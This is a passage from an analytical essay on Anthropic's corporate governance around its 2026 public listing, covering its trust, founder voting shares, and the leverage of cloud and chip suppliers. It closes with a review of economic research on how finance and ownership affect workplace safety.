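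This exception could matter a lot, because Anthropic used a similar argument about rivals in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause. But management writes the reports, and someone has to decide that a report relies "heavily" on the argument.

Outside that case, the trust has little say over a release. Popular AI points out that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, said he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such questions. OpenAI's foundation has a clearer power on paper, since one of its committees can halt a release.

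Anthropic's board could fire a chief executive who ignored its concerns about a model. But that would be a drastic response to one release, and OpenAI's directors had to take Altman back four days after they fired him.

### How investors lost their seat on the board

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, when investors still had some formal power over the company. At first, the trust controlled one of five board seats and was due to control three at an unspecified later date, according to The Information. A supermajority of shareholders could modify the trust, but Anthropic didn't reveal how large that majority had to be.

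Some people in the effective altruism community saw this as a loophole. One imagined an activist investor who buys enough shares to reach the threshold, replaces the managers with profit-seekers, and sells once the share price has risen. The same critic thought some check on the trustees was reasonable, but was uneasy about how much of the company Amazon and Google owned. One suggested remedy was to make votes proportional to the square root of each holder's shares, so that an investor with 100 times as many shares as an employee would have only ten times as many votes.

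Investors holding voting preferred shares also elected a director, Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital, which led the Series C. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required certain decisions, listed in a secret agreement, to have the support of either the investors' director or 61 percent of the board. On a board of seven, 61 percent means five votes, so four directors chosen by the trust could not have made such a decision alone.

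By autumn 2026 the charter no longer contained this rule, though the investors' director could still affect some new stock issues and may have had other rights under a private contract. The listing then ended the investors' right to a board seat. Razavi or another investor can still serve, but only with the support of the founders or the trust.

The trust appears to have gained its majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By loops's count, that meant the trust had chosen four of the seven directors. It lost the majority about five weeks later when one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned. That left the board split three to three, and the charter let Dario Amodei break a tie as long as he had no conflict of interest. The trust still hadn't filled the seat in early October.

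The trust still has the right to elect a majority of the board, but the empty seat suggests that the trustees saw no urgent need for a majority, even while Anthropic was deciding who would control the company after the listing.

In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described plans to give the founders extra votes to protect them from outside shareholders. Anthropic's leaders had not had such votes before. In September, the company asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. They evidently agreed, because Anthropic had the Class F share when it listed.

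The investors thus gave up their remaining influence. They may have trusted the founders, or not cared who ran the company while its value was rising so fast. They also had a practical reason to agree, since a listing would let them sell their shares easily.

For most of this period, outsiders couldn't read the trust's rules. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque on October 22. Anthropic filed the trust agreement four days later. Public investors got no control over the mission, but selling shares to them led Anthropic to publish the rules that are supposed to protect that mission.

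### The argument for voteless investors

In Hart and Zingales's model, the threat of a takeover drives "amoral drift" because directors adopt a harmful but profitable policy before a bidder can. At Anthropic, a bidder could buy all the Class A stock and still not gain control, so the directors have no reason to adopt such a policy pre-emptively.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about pressure from investors in general. According to KSL, it says the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that its plans for later changes in control are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the Class T share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit rules.

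Investors don't seem to pay much less for shares in companies that limit their votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years after going public, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points.

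Selection is at least as likely to explain these returns as founders running companies better when nobody can outvote them. A founder with a very promising company can insist on keeping control, while one who struggles to find investors has to offer them votes. Even so, the returns make it less likely that insulation will cut Anthropic off from capital.

### Pressure that doesn't need a vote

Shareholders who can't vote can still sell, and a falling share price would make it easier for rivals to hire Anthropic's employees and more expensive for Anthropic to raise new capital. At $83 a share, Anthropic can raise $50 billion by selling about 600 million shares. At half that price, it would have to sell 1.2 billion, and existing shareholders' stakes would shrink by about twice as much.

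If the share price fell a tenth below the offer price, each founder would also lose about $2 billion on paper. They have promised to give most of their stock away, so much of that loss would fall on the causes they support. But like Tallinn, a person who hopes to fund good work with the money has a reason to protect the share price.

Anthropic could afford a short delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Losing all that revenue would use up about an eighth of the cash. Delaying one new model would cost much less, because customers would keep paying for the existing ones.

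A long delay would be harder to afford. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and its cash plus the proceeds of the listing and the private sale would cover less than a third of that. It needs rapidly growing sales, more capital or both. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. A company that believed this would expect a year's pause to do it serious harm, even if its shareholders had no votes and never complained.

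Sharma suggests that before the board approves a launch, a lab's finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would cost, including its effect on cash, sales forecasts and staff pay. This is a sensible way to find out how insulated a company is, because the power to order a delay is of little use if a three-month delay would cause a financial crisis.

The law lets Anthropic's directors decide how much weight to give its public benefit purpose, so the purpose doesn't settle what they should do under this pressure. The board could cite it to justify a delay, or could argue that a delay would harm humanity by giving the lead to a less careful rival.

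Much therefore depends on who the directors and trustees are. Frazier calls the trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve on it. He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so a like-minded group could keep control for decades.

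The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trustees are meant to have. In late October the trust had four members:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a think tank on national security.
- Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard who advises the government on national security.

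The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members seem well able to spot a conflict of interest or a reckless business plan. They may have more trouble judging whether a technical safety test was good enough, and would then have to rely on advice from the people whose work they are checking.

Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, complains in general terms that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery". He is right if he means a clear procedure for stopping a release. Anthropic's rules cover who elects whom in great detail, but give much less detail on what happens when the chief executive wants to release a model and the board doesn't.

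### Founders in place of investors

Insulation from investors protects whatever the people in control want to do. Musk used the same basic method at SpaceX, where shares with extra votes let him ignore complaints from pension funds. Public shareholders have almost no power at either company, so votes alone can't explain why the two have very different safety records.

Anthropic's founders face more checks than Musk does. They can't choose most of the directors, a majority of the seven founders must agree on how to use the Class F share, and the share disappears once most of them have left. But these checks are weaker than they look, because the trust has been slow to fill its seats and the founders may be able to overrule it with the employees' help. Daniela Amodei can also sit on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. Most listed companies must leave that committee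 to independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt from some Nasdaq rules because the trust controls its board.

Anyone who mainly fears that the market will push every lab towards recklessness should prefer insulated founders, who can refuse, to investor control. But the founders may be wrong about a model's risks, or may change as they become richer and more powerful. Shareholders who noticed this could not remove them, and the trust could do so only through its directors.

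### The dispute with the Pentagon

The best test so far of whether Anthropic can resist its investors came in February 2026, when it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It lost the government's business as a result. The Defense Department also designated it a supply-chain risk, which can scare off other customers who work with the military. So investors had good financial reasons to want a compromise.

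Reuters reported in March that some investors were pushing for Anthropic to de-escalate the dispute. That is milder than asking it to drop the two bans, since a company can soften its tone without changing its policy. No investor is publicly known to have threatened to withhold money. Anthropic stuck to its refusal and fought the designation in court. A federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, though Axios still described the litigation as unfinished in October.

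The dispute didn't stop Anthropic from raising money either. Three months after the refusal, it raised $65 billion at about two and a half times its February valuation. Its sales were growing fast enough to make the lost contracts seem small, which probably mattered more to investors than any admiration for its stand.

Anthropic's present share structure can't explain why the founders held out in February. The Class F share didn't exist then, the trust had not yet chosen a majority of the directors, and investors still had a director of their own. The founders therefore had much weaker protection than they have now. Their convictions and a booming business seem to have mattered more than the rules about votes.

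The refusal may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seemed to. Many AI researchers dislike military work, so giving in could have driven away staff the company needed, and refusing may have made some customers trust it more. Delaying its best model for six months while a rival took its customers would be a harder test, because investors, employees and founders would all lose money.

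## Dependence: the power of cloud and chip suppliers that own shares

Amazon and Google own 28 percent of Anthropic and have no votes, but they supply much of the computing power that Claude runs on. Dependence here means the leverage a supplier has because it is hard to replace. A fund with no other ties to Anthropic is replaced as soon as it sells its shares to another investor. But if a company supplying a tenth of Anthropic's chips left, customers would get slower answers, or researchers would have to stop training a model, until Anthropic found machines elsewhere.

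After the November listing, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. Lichtenberg values the stakes at about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Amazon also has older notes that it can convert into shares only while its stake is at or below 12 percent. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that the notes are equivalent to 1.84 billion shares, of which only 293 million converted at the listing. The 12 percent cap and the 14.6 percent figure are presumably based on different share counts. Amazon chose not to waive the cap. This cost it little, because the remaining notes also gain value when the share price rises.

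### Computing power

Anthropic's largest supply contracts, as its filings of October and November 2026 describe them, are with companies that mostly own some of its stock:

| Supplier | Shares in Anthropic | Spending | Contract runs until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | 14.6% | At least $110 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Earlier shares, plus $1 billion bought at the listing | At least $47.2 billion | June 2033 |
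| Broadcom | $1 billion bought at the listing | About $125 billion in rent for chips | Five-year term |
| SpaceX | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029, but either side can leave in 2027 |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that it can end these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the problem, although it can also drop any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the machines.

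Spread evenly, the Google and Amazon minimums come to a little over $27 billion a year. If Anthropic held back a finished model for three months, it would still owe the two companies nearly $7 billion for that period, though it would have revenue from its older models to put toward the payments. These fixed payments give Anthropic a reason to release the model, but they also give the suppliers less reason to complain about a delay, since they collect the minimum either way.

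A threat by Amazon to switch off Anthropic's servers would be hard to believe, because Amazon would be endangering a $110 billion contract and a stake worth even more. But a supplier that is short of chips can apply pressure more quietly by serving other customers first. Anthropic's prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, warns that the cloud companies may favor their own needs or those of "competitors in which they have invested". Amazon and Microsoft both own part of OpenAI. Anthropic would find it very difficult to prove that a late delivery was a punishment.

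A supplier can have this leverage without owning any shares. SpaceX, which makes the rival Grok models, is renting machines to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month once all of them are running. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter. From early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Musk would lose a lot by cancelling, since one month's rent is more than xAI and X together took in during the first quarter. Still, he has no stake in Anthropic's success beyond the rent. Amazon's shares give it an extra reason not to hurt Anthropic, so a supplier that is also an owner may be safer to depend on.

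### Sales through the investors' marketplaces

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep a fee. According to Lichtenberg, sales through these marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (roughly $14.6 billion of $33 billion), up from 11 percent in 2023.

*Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Anthropic says it contracts directly with customers under these arrangements. A cloud company therefore couldn't simply keep the customers if a partnership ended. But a bank that pays for Claude through its Amazon bill would have to set up a new account, and some customers would instead choose another model that their cloud company offers.

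A marketplace contract can also affect when a lab releases a model. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that in at least one partnership, the lab effectively couldn't launch a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. Such a clause could rule out a cautious trial in which a lab first offers the model only through its own service and watches how people use it, though it doesn't force the lab to release a model. The commission didn't name the lab, and no lab has publicly blamed a clause like this for a decision about safety.

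### Money released at milestones

In spring 2026 Google and Amazon each bought Anthropic shares and promised further funding. Google's further funding depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Google can postpone payments if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. Zinner puts this funding at up to $20 billion, while *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) puts it at $30 billion. The $10 billion of shares that Google bought at the listing may explain the difference. Amazon is to pay its further $15 billion in three equal parts as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

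Anthropic blacked out the targets when it published the contracts, so they could include a safety condition. The conditions that outsiders can read all reward growth in sales or chips. A lab that kept its best model off the market for a year might miss a revenue target and lose access to money just when it needed it. So far the targets haven't mattered much. Anthropic says it has exceeded Google's revenue targets in the past, and at the end of June it hadn't drawn any of the money.

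The price of Amazon's April investment is better evidence that suppliers have bargaining power. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon invested at a valuation of $350 billion when other investors were offering to invest at more than $800 billion. At the higher valuation, the shares Amazon got for $5 billion would have cost more than $11 billion.

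Amazon may have paid this price because the two companies settled the terms around February, when investors in Anthropic's funding round also paid a price based on $350 billion. But Anthropic badly needed Amazon's computing power. Demand for its coding tools had taken it by surprise, and it was scrambling to find capacity, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. In the same weeks it signed up for as much as five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon. Selling shares cheaply has no direct effect on safety, but it is a sign of how much a lab may concede to a supplier it can't replace.

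### Inside information

Amazon obtained the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about those issues. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists these rights, with some details redacted.

The FTC's staff found that cloud companies could learn a great deal about their partners. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one was told about important decisions in advance. At least one partnership let the companies place engineers inside each other's teams. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and a document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model was competitive. The FTC withheld most of the names, so readers usually can't tell which company did what.

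Such access could make a lab safer. An engineer who works alongside a lab's researchers may notice a skipped test, and a shareholder with a right to advise management can object before the release. Anthropic's early backers are not known to have had any right as definite as Amazon's. But a supplier that learns how to build a similar model may release its own sooner, which would reduce the benefit of the lab's caution. Neither authority reported an example of either effect.

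### OpenAI's suppliers

OpenAI relied on a single supplier for much longer. Microsoft became its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, built a supercomputer only for OpenAI, and was able to offer jobs to its staff when the board fired Altman in November 2023. That month Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people and computing power to continue the work. OpenAI has since found other suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) attributes about $730 billion of computing contracts to OpenAI, including some $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. It counts $248 billion with Amazon for both labs, or roughly $138 billion for OpenAI after subtracting Anthropic's minimum. Amazon and Nvidia are strategic investors in OpenAI too. Nvidia is harder to avoid than any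 one cloud company, because many cloud companies rent out its chips. AIStockWire lists about $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, but most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are secret, so it's hard to tell which lab could more easily leave a supplier.

### What the competition authorities found

UK merger law can apply even when nobody buys a majority of a company. The lowest level of control it recognizes is "material influence", the ability to affect another company's commercial policy, such as its strategy, without necessarily having the votes to decide it. In 2024 the CMA considered whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It looked at Amazon's investment, its supply of computing power, the sale of Claude through its marketplace, and its right to advise Anthropic's managers. Amazon said it had no material influence.

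The CMA never decided whether that was true, because it can review a deal only if the business is large enough in the UK. Anthropic's UK sales did not exceed £70 million a year, and the CMA found no UK market in which the two companies together had a 25 percent share. Its decision is therefore not evidence that Amazon lacked influence. The CMA did say that a contract for computing power can create material influence if the lab becomes dependent on the supplier. Anthropic's UK sales have almost certainly passed £70 million since then, because that is about 0.2 percent of the company's total annualized sales as of May 2026.

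The CMA also decided in November 2024 that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation, according to its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave it no new merger to review. In its view, Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved up to a higher level of control.

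The FTC's staff had better access to documents, because in January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information. The staff studied what the companies sent up to September and found that the labs had to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's own cloud. One cloud company noted that building machines for its partner carried little risk, since it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the lab ran out of money. A lab that loses its supplier has no such easy alternative, so the lab is the more dependent of the two.

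These inquiries were about competition, so they provide only limited evidence about safety. The CMA asked who could influence a lab's commercial policy, which might include release dates, but it didn't investigate whether Amazon had ever changed a release date. The FTC's staff described the rights in the contracts and said that companies had used them to varying degrees. They didn't try to measure whether labs with more demanding partners tested their models less. The staff also cautioned that their report wasn't a formal legal or economic analysis.

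One passage in the FTC report mentions safety. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, a spokesperson promised regular meetings with partners and "stronger collaboration across safety and security". Such meetings let Microsoft ask questions, but they don't give it the power to stop a model.

It isn't clear what US officials will do with the FTC's findings. The law firm Troutman thought their significance remained uncertain under the Trump administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025). Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry, told Axios in November 2026 that Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

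### Amazon's call to the White House

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model with extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers tested it, found a weakness in the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the weakness on a call with White House officials. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

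The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls that banned foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic took this to be in effect a ban on the models and pulled its most powerful ones. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

Amazon is the only investor in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI known to have set off the withdrawal of a model. But there is no public sign that it was trying to discipline Anthropic. Amazon reported the weakness to Anthropic, as a careful customer might, and isn't known to have demanded a withdrawal or threatened to involve the government. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, which suggests that he wasn't singling out Anthropic.

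A more cynical explanation is rivalry, since Amazon sells its own Nova models and has a stake in OpenAI. It might have gained some business if customers lost access to Claude, but it stood to lose much more. Estimates that Nolan reported a week before the call put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at roughly $135 billion to $160 billion. A 5 percent fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon about $7 billion on paper, besides any lost fees from selling Claude. Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response, in which case he wouldn't have weighed these costs.

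Two people familiar with Amazon said the conversation was almost accidental. By their account, Jassy already had a call scheduled with the White House about something else, and the officials suggested speaking to Bessent. This version suits Amazon, which wouldn't want to be known for informing on its partners. A person familiar with Anthropic complained mainly about the government, saying it had not previously indicated that it considered exporting Fable 5 a threat to national security. That is compatible with what Amazon's side said.

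The officials had their own reasons to act. They had been fighting with Anthropic over the military's use of Claude since February, and security agencies were uneasy about how many companies were getting access to Mythos. If the same warning had been about a lab on better terms with the administration, officials might have just called the lab and had the problem fixed quickly. Some experts defended the order as wise caution, while others thought it was heavy-handed.

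The subject therefore most likely came up by chance, and the government's distrust of Anthropic probably explains much of what followed. Amazon didn't need to be a shareholder to test Fable 5, because the model was on general release. An independent security researcher could have found the same weakness, but would have struggled to reach the treasury secretary within a day. Amazon had that access because of its size and importance, and would have had it without owning shares in Anthropic.

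This assessment could change if emails showed that Jassy had planned to raise the matter, or that Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's report. Even if the call was unplanned, it may affect how labs behave. A lab that knows its suppliers test its models and talk to officials has reason to test more thoroughly before a release, but also to show its suppliers as little as possible.

### How a rich supplier can help

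A lab with rich suppliers may find it easier to be careful. Unlike venture funds, Amazon and Google can hold their shares for as long as they like and earn money in the meantime by renting computing power to the lab. Amazon's older loans to Anthropic are also interest-free.

Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for its chips, according to Rijo. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead of collecting in cash. Anthropic's rent averages about $25 billion a year, so the notes could cover roughly 20 months of it. Anthropic could therefore postpone one of its biggest bills if a delayed model left it short of cash, though it would owe more later.

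Anthropic has plenty of cash for now. Mowshowitz notes that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It can therefore miss one of Google's revenue targets and still pay its staff.

Anthropic has also avoided relying on a single supplier. Amazon remains its main cloud provider and training partner, but all three of the largest clouds offer Claude, according to its Series H announcement (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If one supplier demanded that Anthropic skip a safety test, the others would probably welcome the extra business. But they would need spare machines, and Anthropic's scramble for capacity in 2026 suggests that moving a large share of its work would take many months.

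These suppliers can wait for profits, but they still want growth. Amazon is building data centers for Anthropic's future models and would not want a two-year pause in training them. It has much less reason to object if Anthropic holds back one model for three months, because Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments and keep selling its older models. If a supplier agreed to suspend those payments while a lab fixed a dangerous model, that would be strong evidence that suppliers can make caution easier. No supplier is publicly known to have offered this.

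## Financial pressure and safety in other industries

Three AI labs are too few to measure how investors affect a company's safety, and nobody counts the harm each lab causes. Factories, mines, airlines and nursing homes have much better records. Many American employers must log every injury that needs more than first aid, and their owners and finances change often, so economists can track thousands of workplaces through such changes. They have found that some investors make workplaces safer and others make them more dangerous.

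### Cash and debt

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from about 25,000 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 listed companies that owned them between 2002 and 2009. They mainly compared different years at the same workplace, so the results don't depend on foundries being riskier than offices. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, its workplaces had about 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. Injuries were not related to the company's later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing.

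A bad manager could still have caused both the debt and the injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent, a windfall for those that had such profits.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies with a lot of debt about to fall due.
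- Between 2002 and 2008 the price of oil rose from around $25 to over $130 a barrel, so oil producers had more cash to spend on their other businesses.

For each event, they paired affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how injuries changed:

effect of cash = change at affected workplaces − change at similar unaffected workplaces

Anything that changes injuries equally at both kinds of workplace, such as a new safety law, cancels out in the comparison. All three events led to the same conclusion. An increase in yearly cash flow equal to about 15 percent of assets, which is a large change, reduced injuries by an estimated 8 to 12 percent.

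The three tests vary in quality. In the financial crisis test, injuries at the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently before the crisis. The oil test rests on 150 workplaces owned by only 19 companies. But to explain the findings, a hidden flaw would have to push all three results in the same direction, which is rather unlikely.

Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and federal investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

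Airlines show a similar pattern. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accidents of 35 American airlines each year between 1957 and 1986 with their profit margins the year before. Airlines had about 7 percent fewer accidents after a year in which their margin was 7.6 percentage points higher. The link was stronger when she compared each airline only with its own record, so it can't be explained simply by well-run airlines being both safe and profitable. The link was clearest for small airlines, while large ones showed no clear effect, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because regulators watched them more closely.

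Lenders can also worsen safety by trying to get their money back. When a company breaks a loan covenant, its creditors gain a say in how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that the resulting pressure to cut costs makes ordinary employees less safe. Earlier research had mostly praised lenders for monitoring companies well, and both can be true if lenders monitor a company's finances but not its workplace safety.

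### The stock market

Analysts at banks publish forecasts of a listed company's profits, and its shares can fall sharply if it misses them by even a cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, reasoned that a company that exactly met its forecast or just beat it had probably strained to do so. They compared 868 companies over ten years. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they report that injury rates were roughly 12 percent higher at companies that only just met or beat the forecast.

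Employees at these companies seem to have worked faster or longer, and managers seem to have cut spending on things like training and supervision. The link was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. The main weakness is that companies weren't randomly assigned to face this pressure. A rush of orders could both tire workers and lift profits just past the forecast, even if nobody was trying to meet it.

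Analysts can also help safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts are listening. These benefits can coexist with financial pressure from analysts, who can set a target that strains a company and still ask awkward questions about accidents.

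Research on stock market listings is harder to reconcile. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) followed 4,257 American coal mines, some of which changed hands between private and listed companies. When a listed company took over a mine, inspectors found nearly 57 percent more violations of the kind unlikely to cause an accident on any given day. Deaths rose about fourfold relative to the average for all mines in the study. Miners also produced 13 percent more coal per hour, worth about $3.2 million a year in profit at an average mine.

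The listed owners took more of the risks that usually turn out fine, but violations likely to cause an accident did not increase. The whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling, when managers were under pressure and shareholders could not easily tell bad luck from bad management. The mines' records don't show that they were already getting worse before they changed owners. Still, companies chose which mines to buy, and because only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed, a few unusual companies could strongly influence the result.

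*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) covers a broader range of workplaces and reaches the opposite conclusion. In its raw figures, listed companies had 7.9 injuries per 100 employees and private ones had 8.4. It attributes listed companies' better record to closer attention from the press and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones, as one would expect if press coverage had made them more careful.

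These studies may disagree partly because they count different things. A newspaper can report that a warehouse injures many people, but it is unlikely to notice a mine taking a risk that almost never causes an accident. So public attention could reduce everyday injuries but do little to prevent rare disasters.

### Private equity

Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit a few years later. They have more power over managers than almost any other investor, so one might expect them to cut safety first.

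*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that workplaces became safer after private equity firms bought the listed companies that ran them. The study covers American buyouts between 1997 and 2007. It compares each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after. Injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15 percent relative to the other workplaces, starting in the second year. Inspectors making surprise visits also found fewer violations, so the new owners weren't just hiding injuries.

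Executives told the researchers that they collected more information and monitored operations more closely after the buyout. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed or whose shares had traded often, and did not clearly fall at companies that were already private. This may be because the buyout relieved managers of the stock market's short-term demands, though Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative. Injuries fell less where the buyer used more debt. Private equity firms may also have picked companies that were about to improve anyway.

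*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms bought between 2000 and 2017, and 4.2 million short-stay patients across the whole industry. A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes suggests that a buyout raised deaths by about 2 percent. But the homes also admitted healthier patients after the buyout, so this comparison understates the harm.

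To get around this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients tend to choose a home nearby. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of patients who live near a private equity home go there, compared with 10 percent of patients who live farther away. If the two groups are equally healthy but the death rate is 0.5 percentage points higher in the nearby group, the extra deaths must come from the 30 percent whose choice depended on distance. Going to such a home then raises their risk of death by 0.5 divided by 0.3, or about 1.7 percentage points. The study estimated that going to a private equity home increased deaths during the stay or the following 90 days by 11 percent.

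The private equity homes cut the hours of nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, by 3 percent. The homes' interest payments more than tripled. Using patients' distance from the homes accounts for differences in which patients went there, but not fully for differences in which homes the firms bought. The researchers also found small benefits for some patients.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health* follows 56,000 Dutch employees and finds no evidence that buyouts made them less healthy, although they lost income and jobs, especially if they were already in poor health.

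### When owners improve safety

| Study | What changed | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohn and Wardlaw | More debt or less cash | More injuries |
| Rose | Lower airline profits | More accidents, mainly at smaller airlines |
| Caskey and Ozel | Company only just met its forecast | More injuries |
| *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* | More analysts following the company | Fewer injuries |
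| Gilje and Wittry | Listed company took over a coal mine | More deaths and more rare hazards |
| *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* | Listed company instead of a private one | Fewer injuries |
| Cohn and colleagues | Private equity bought a listed company | Fewer injuries |
| Gupta and colleagues | Private equity bought a nursing home | More deaths |

The type of owner alone doesn't determine whether safety improves or worsens, because both outcomes appear with private equity and with the stock market. Much depends on whether harm costs the company money. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that one injury costs the employer about $99,000 through higher wages, lost production and insurance, though they warn that the figure is rough. An owner who wants profit therefore has a reason to prevent injuries. The government pays about three-quarters of nursing homes' revenue, and families hardly respond to published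 quality ratings, so an owner can reduce care and lose very little income.

The cost of accidents also has to come soon enough to affect decisions. A private equity firm that plans to sell a company in five years will benefit from fewer injuries in the second year, but a manager who has to meet a forecast this month may not. A mine operator can ignore a rare hazard for years before anyone dies. A shortage of cash makes the problem worse, because a company may be unable to afford safety measures even when it knows they would save money.

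### Choosing a company and changing it

The results of most of these studies may reflect which companies owners choose rather than how owners change them. Research on venture capital addresses this problem more directly, but it measures business success, not safety.

Sørensen found that pairing matters almost twice as much as influence. To separate the two, Sørensen relied on the way an investor's choice of startups depends on its competitors. Suppose an investor with ten earlier deals is the most experienced in one market but only the fifth most experienced in another. It gets first choice of the startups in the first market, but chooses after four rivals in the second. Its advice should be equally good in both, so if its companies go public more often in the first market, the better choice of startups explains the difference. Sørensen used many such comparisons to estimate how much the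 quality of the startup matters, and attributed the remaining advantage of experienced investors to influence.

This works only if rival investors affect a startup just by changing who invests in it. The assumption would fail if experienced investors crowded into booming markets where every startup does well.

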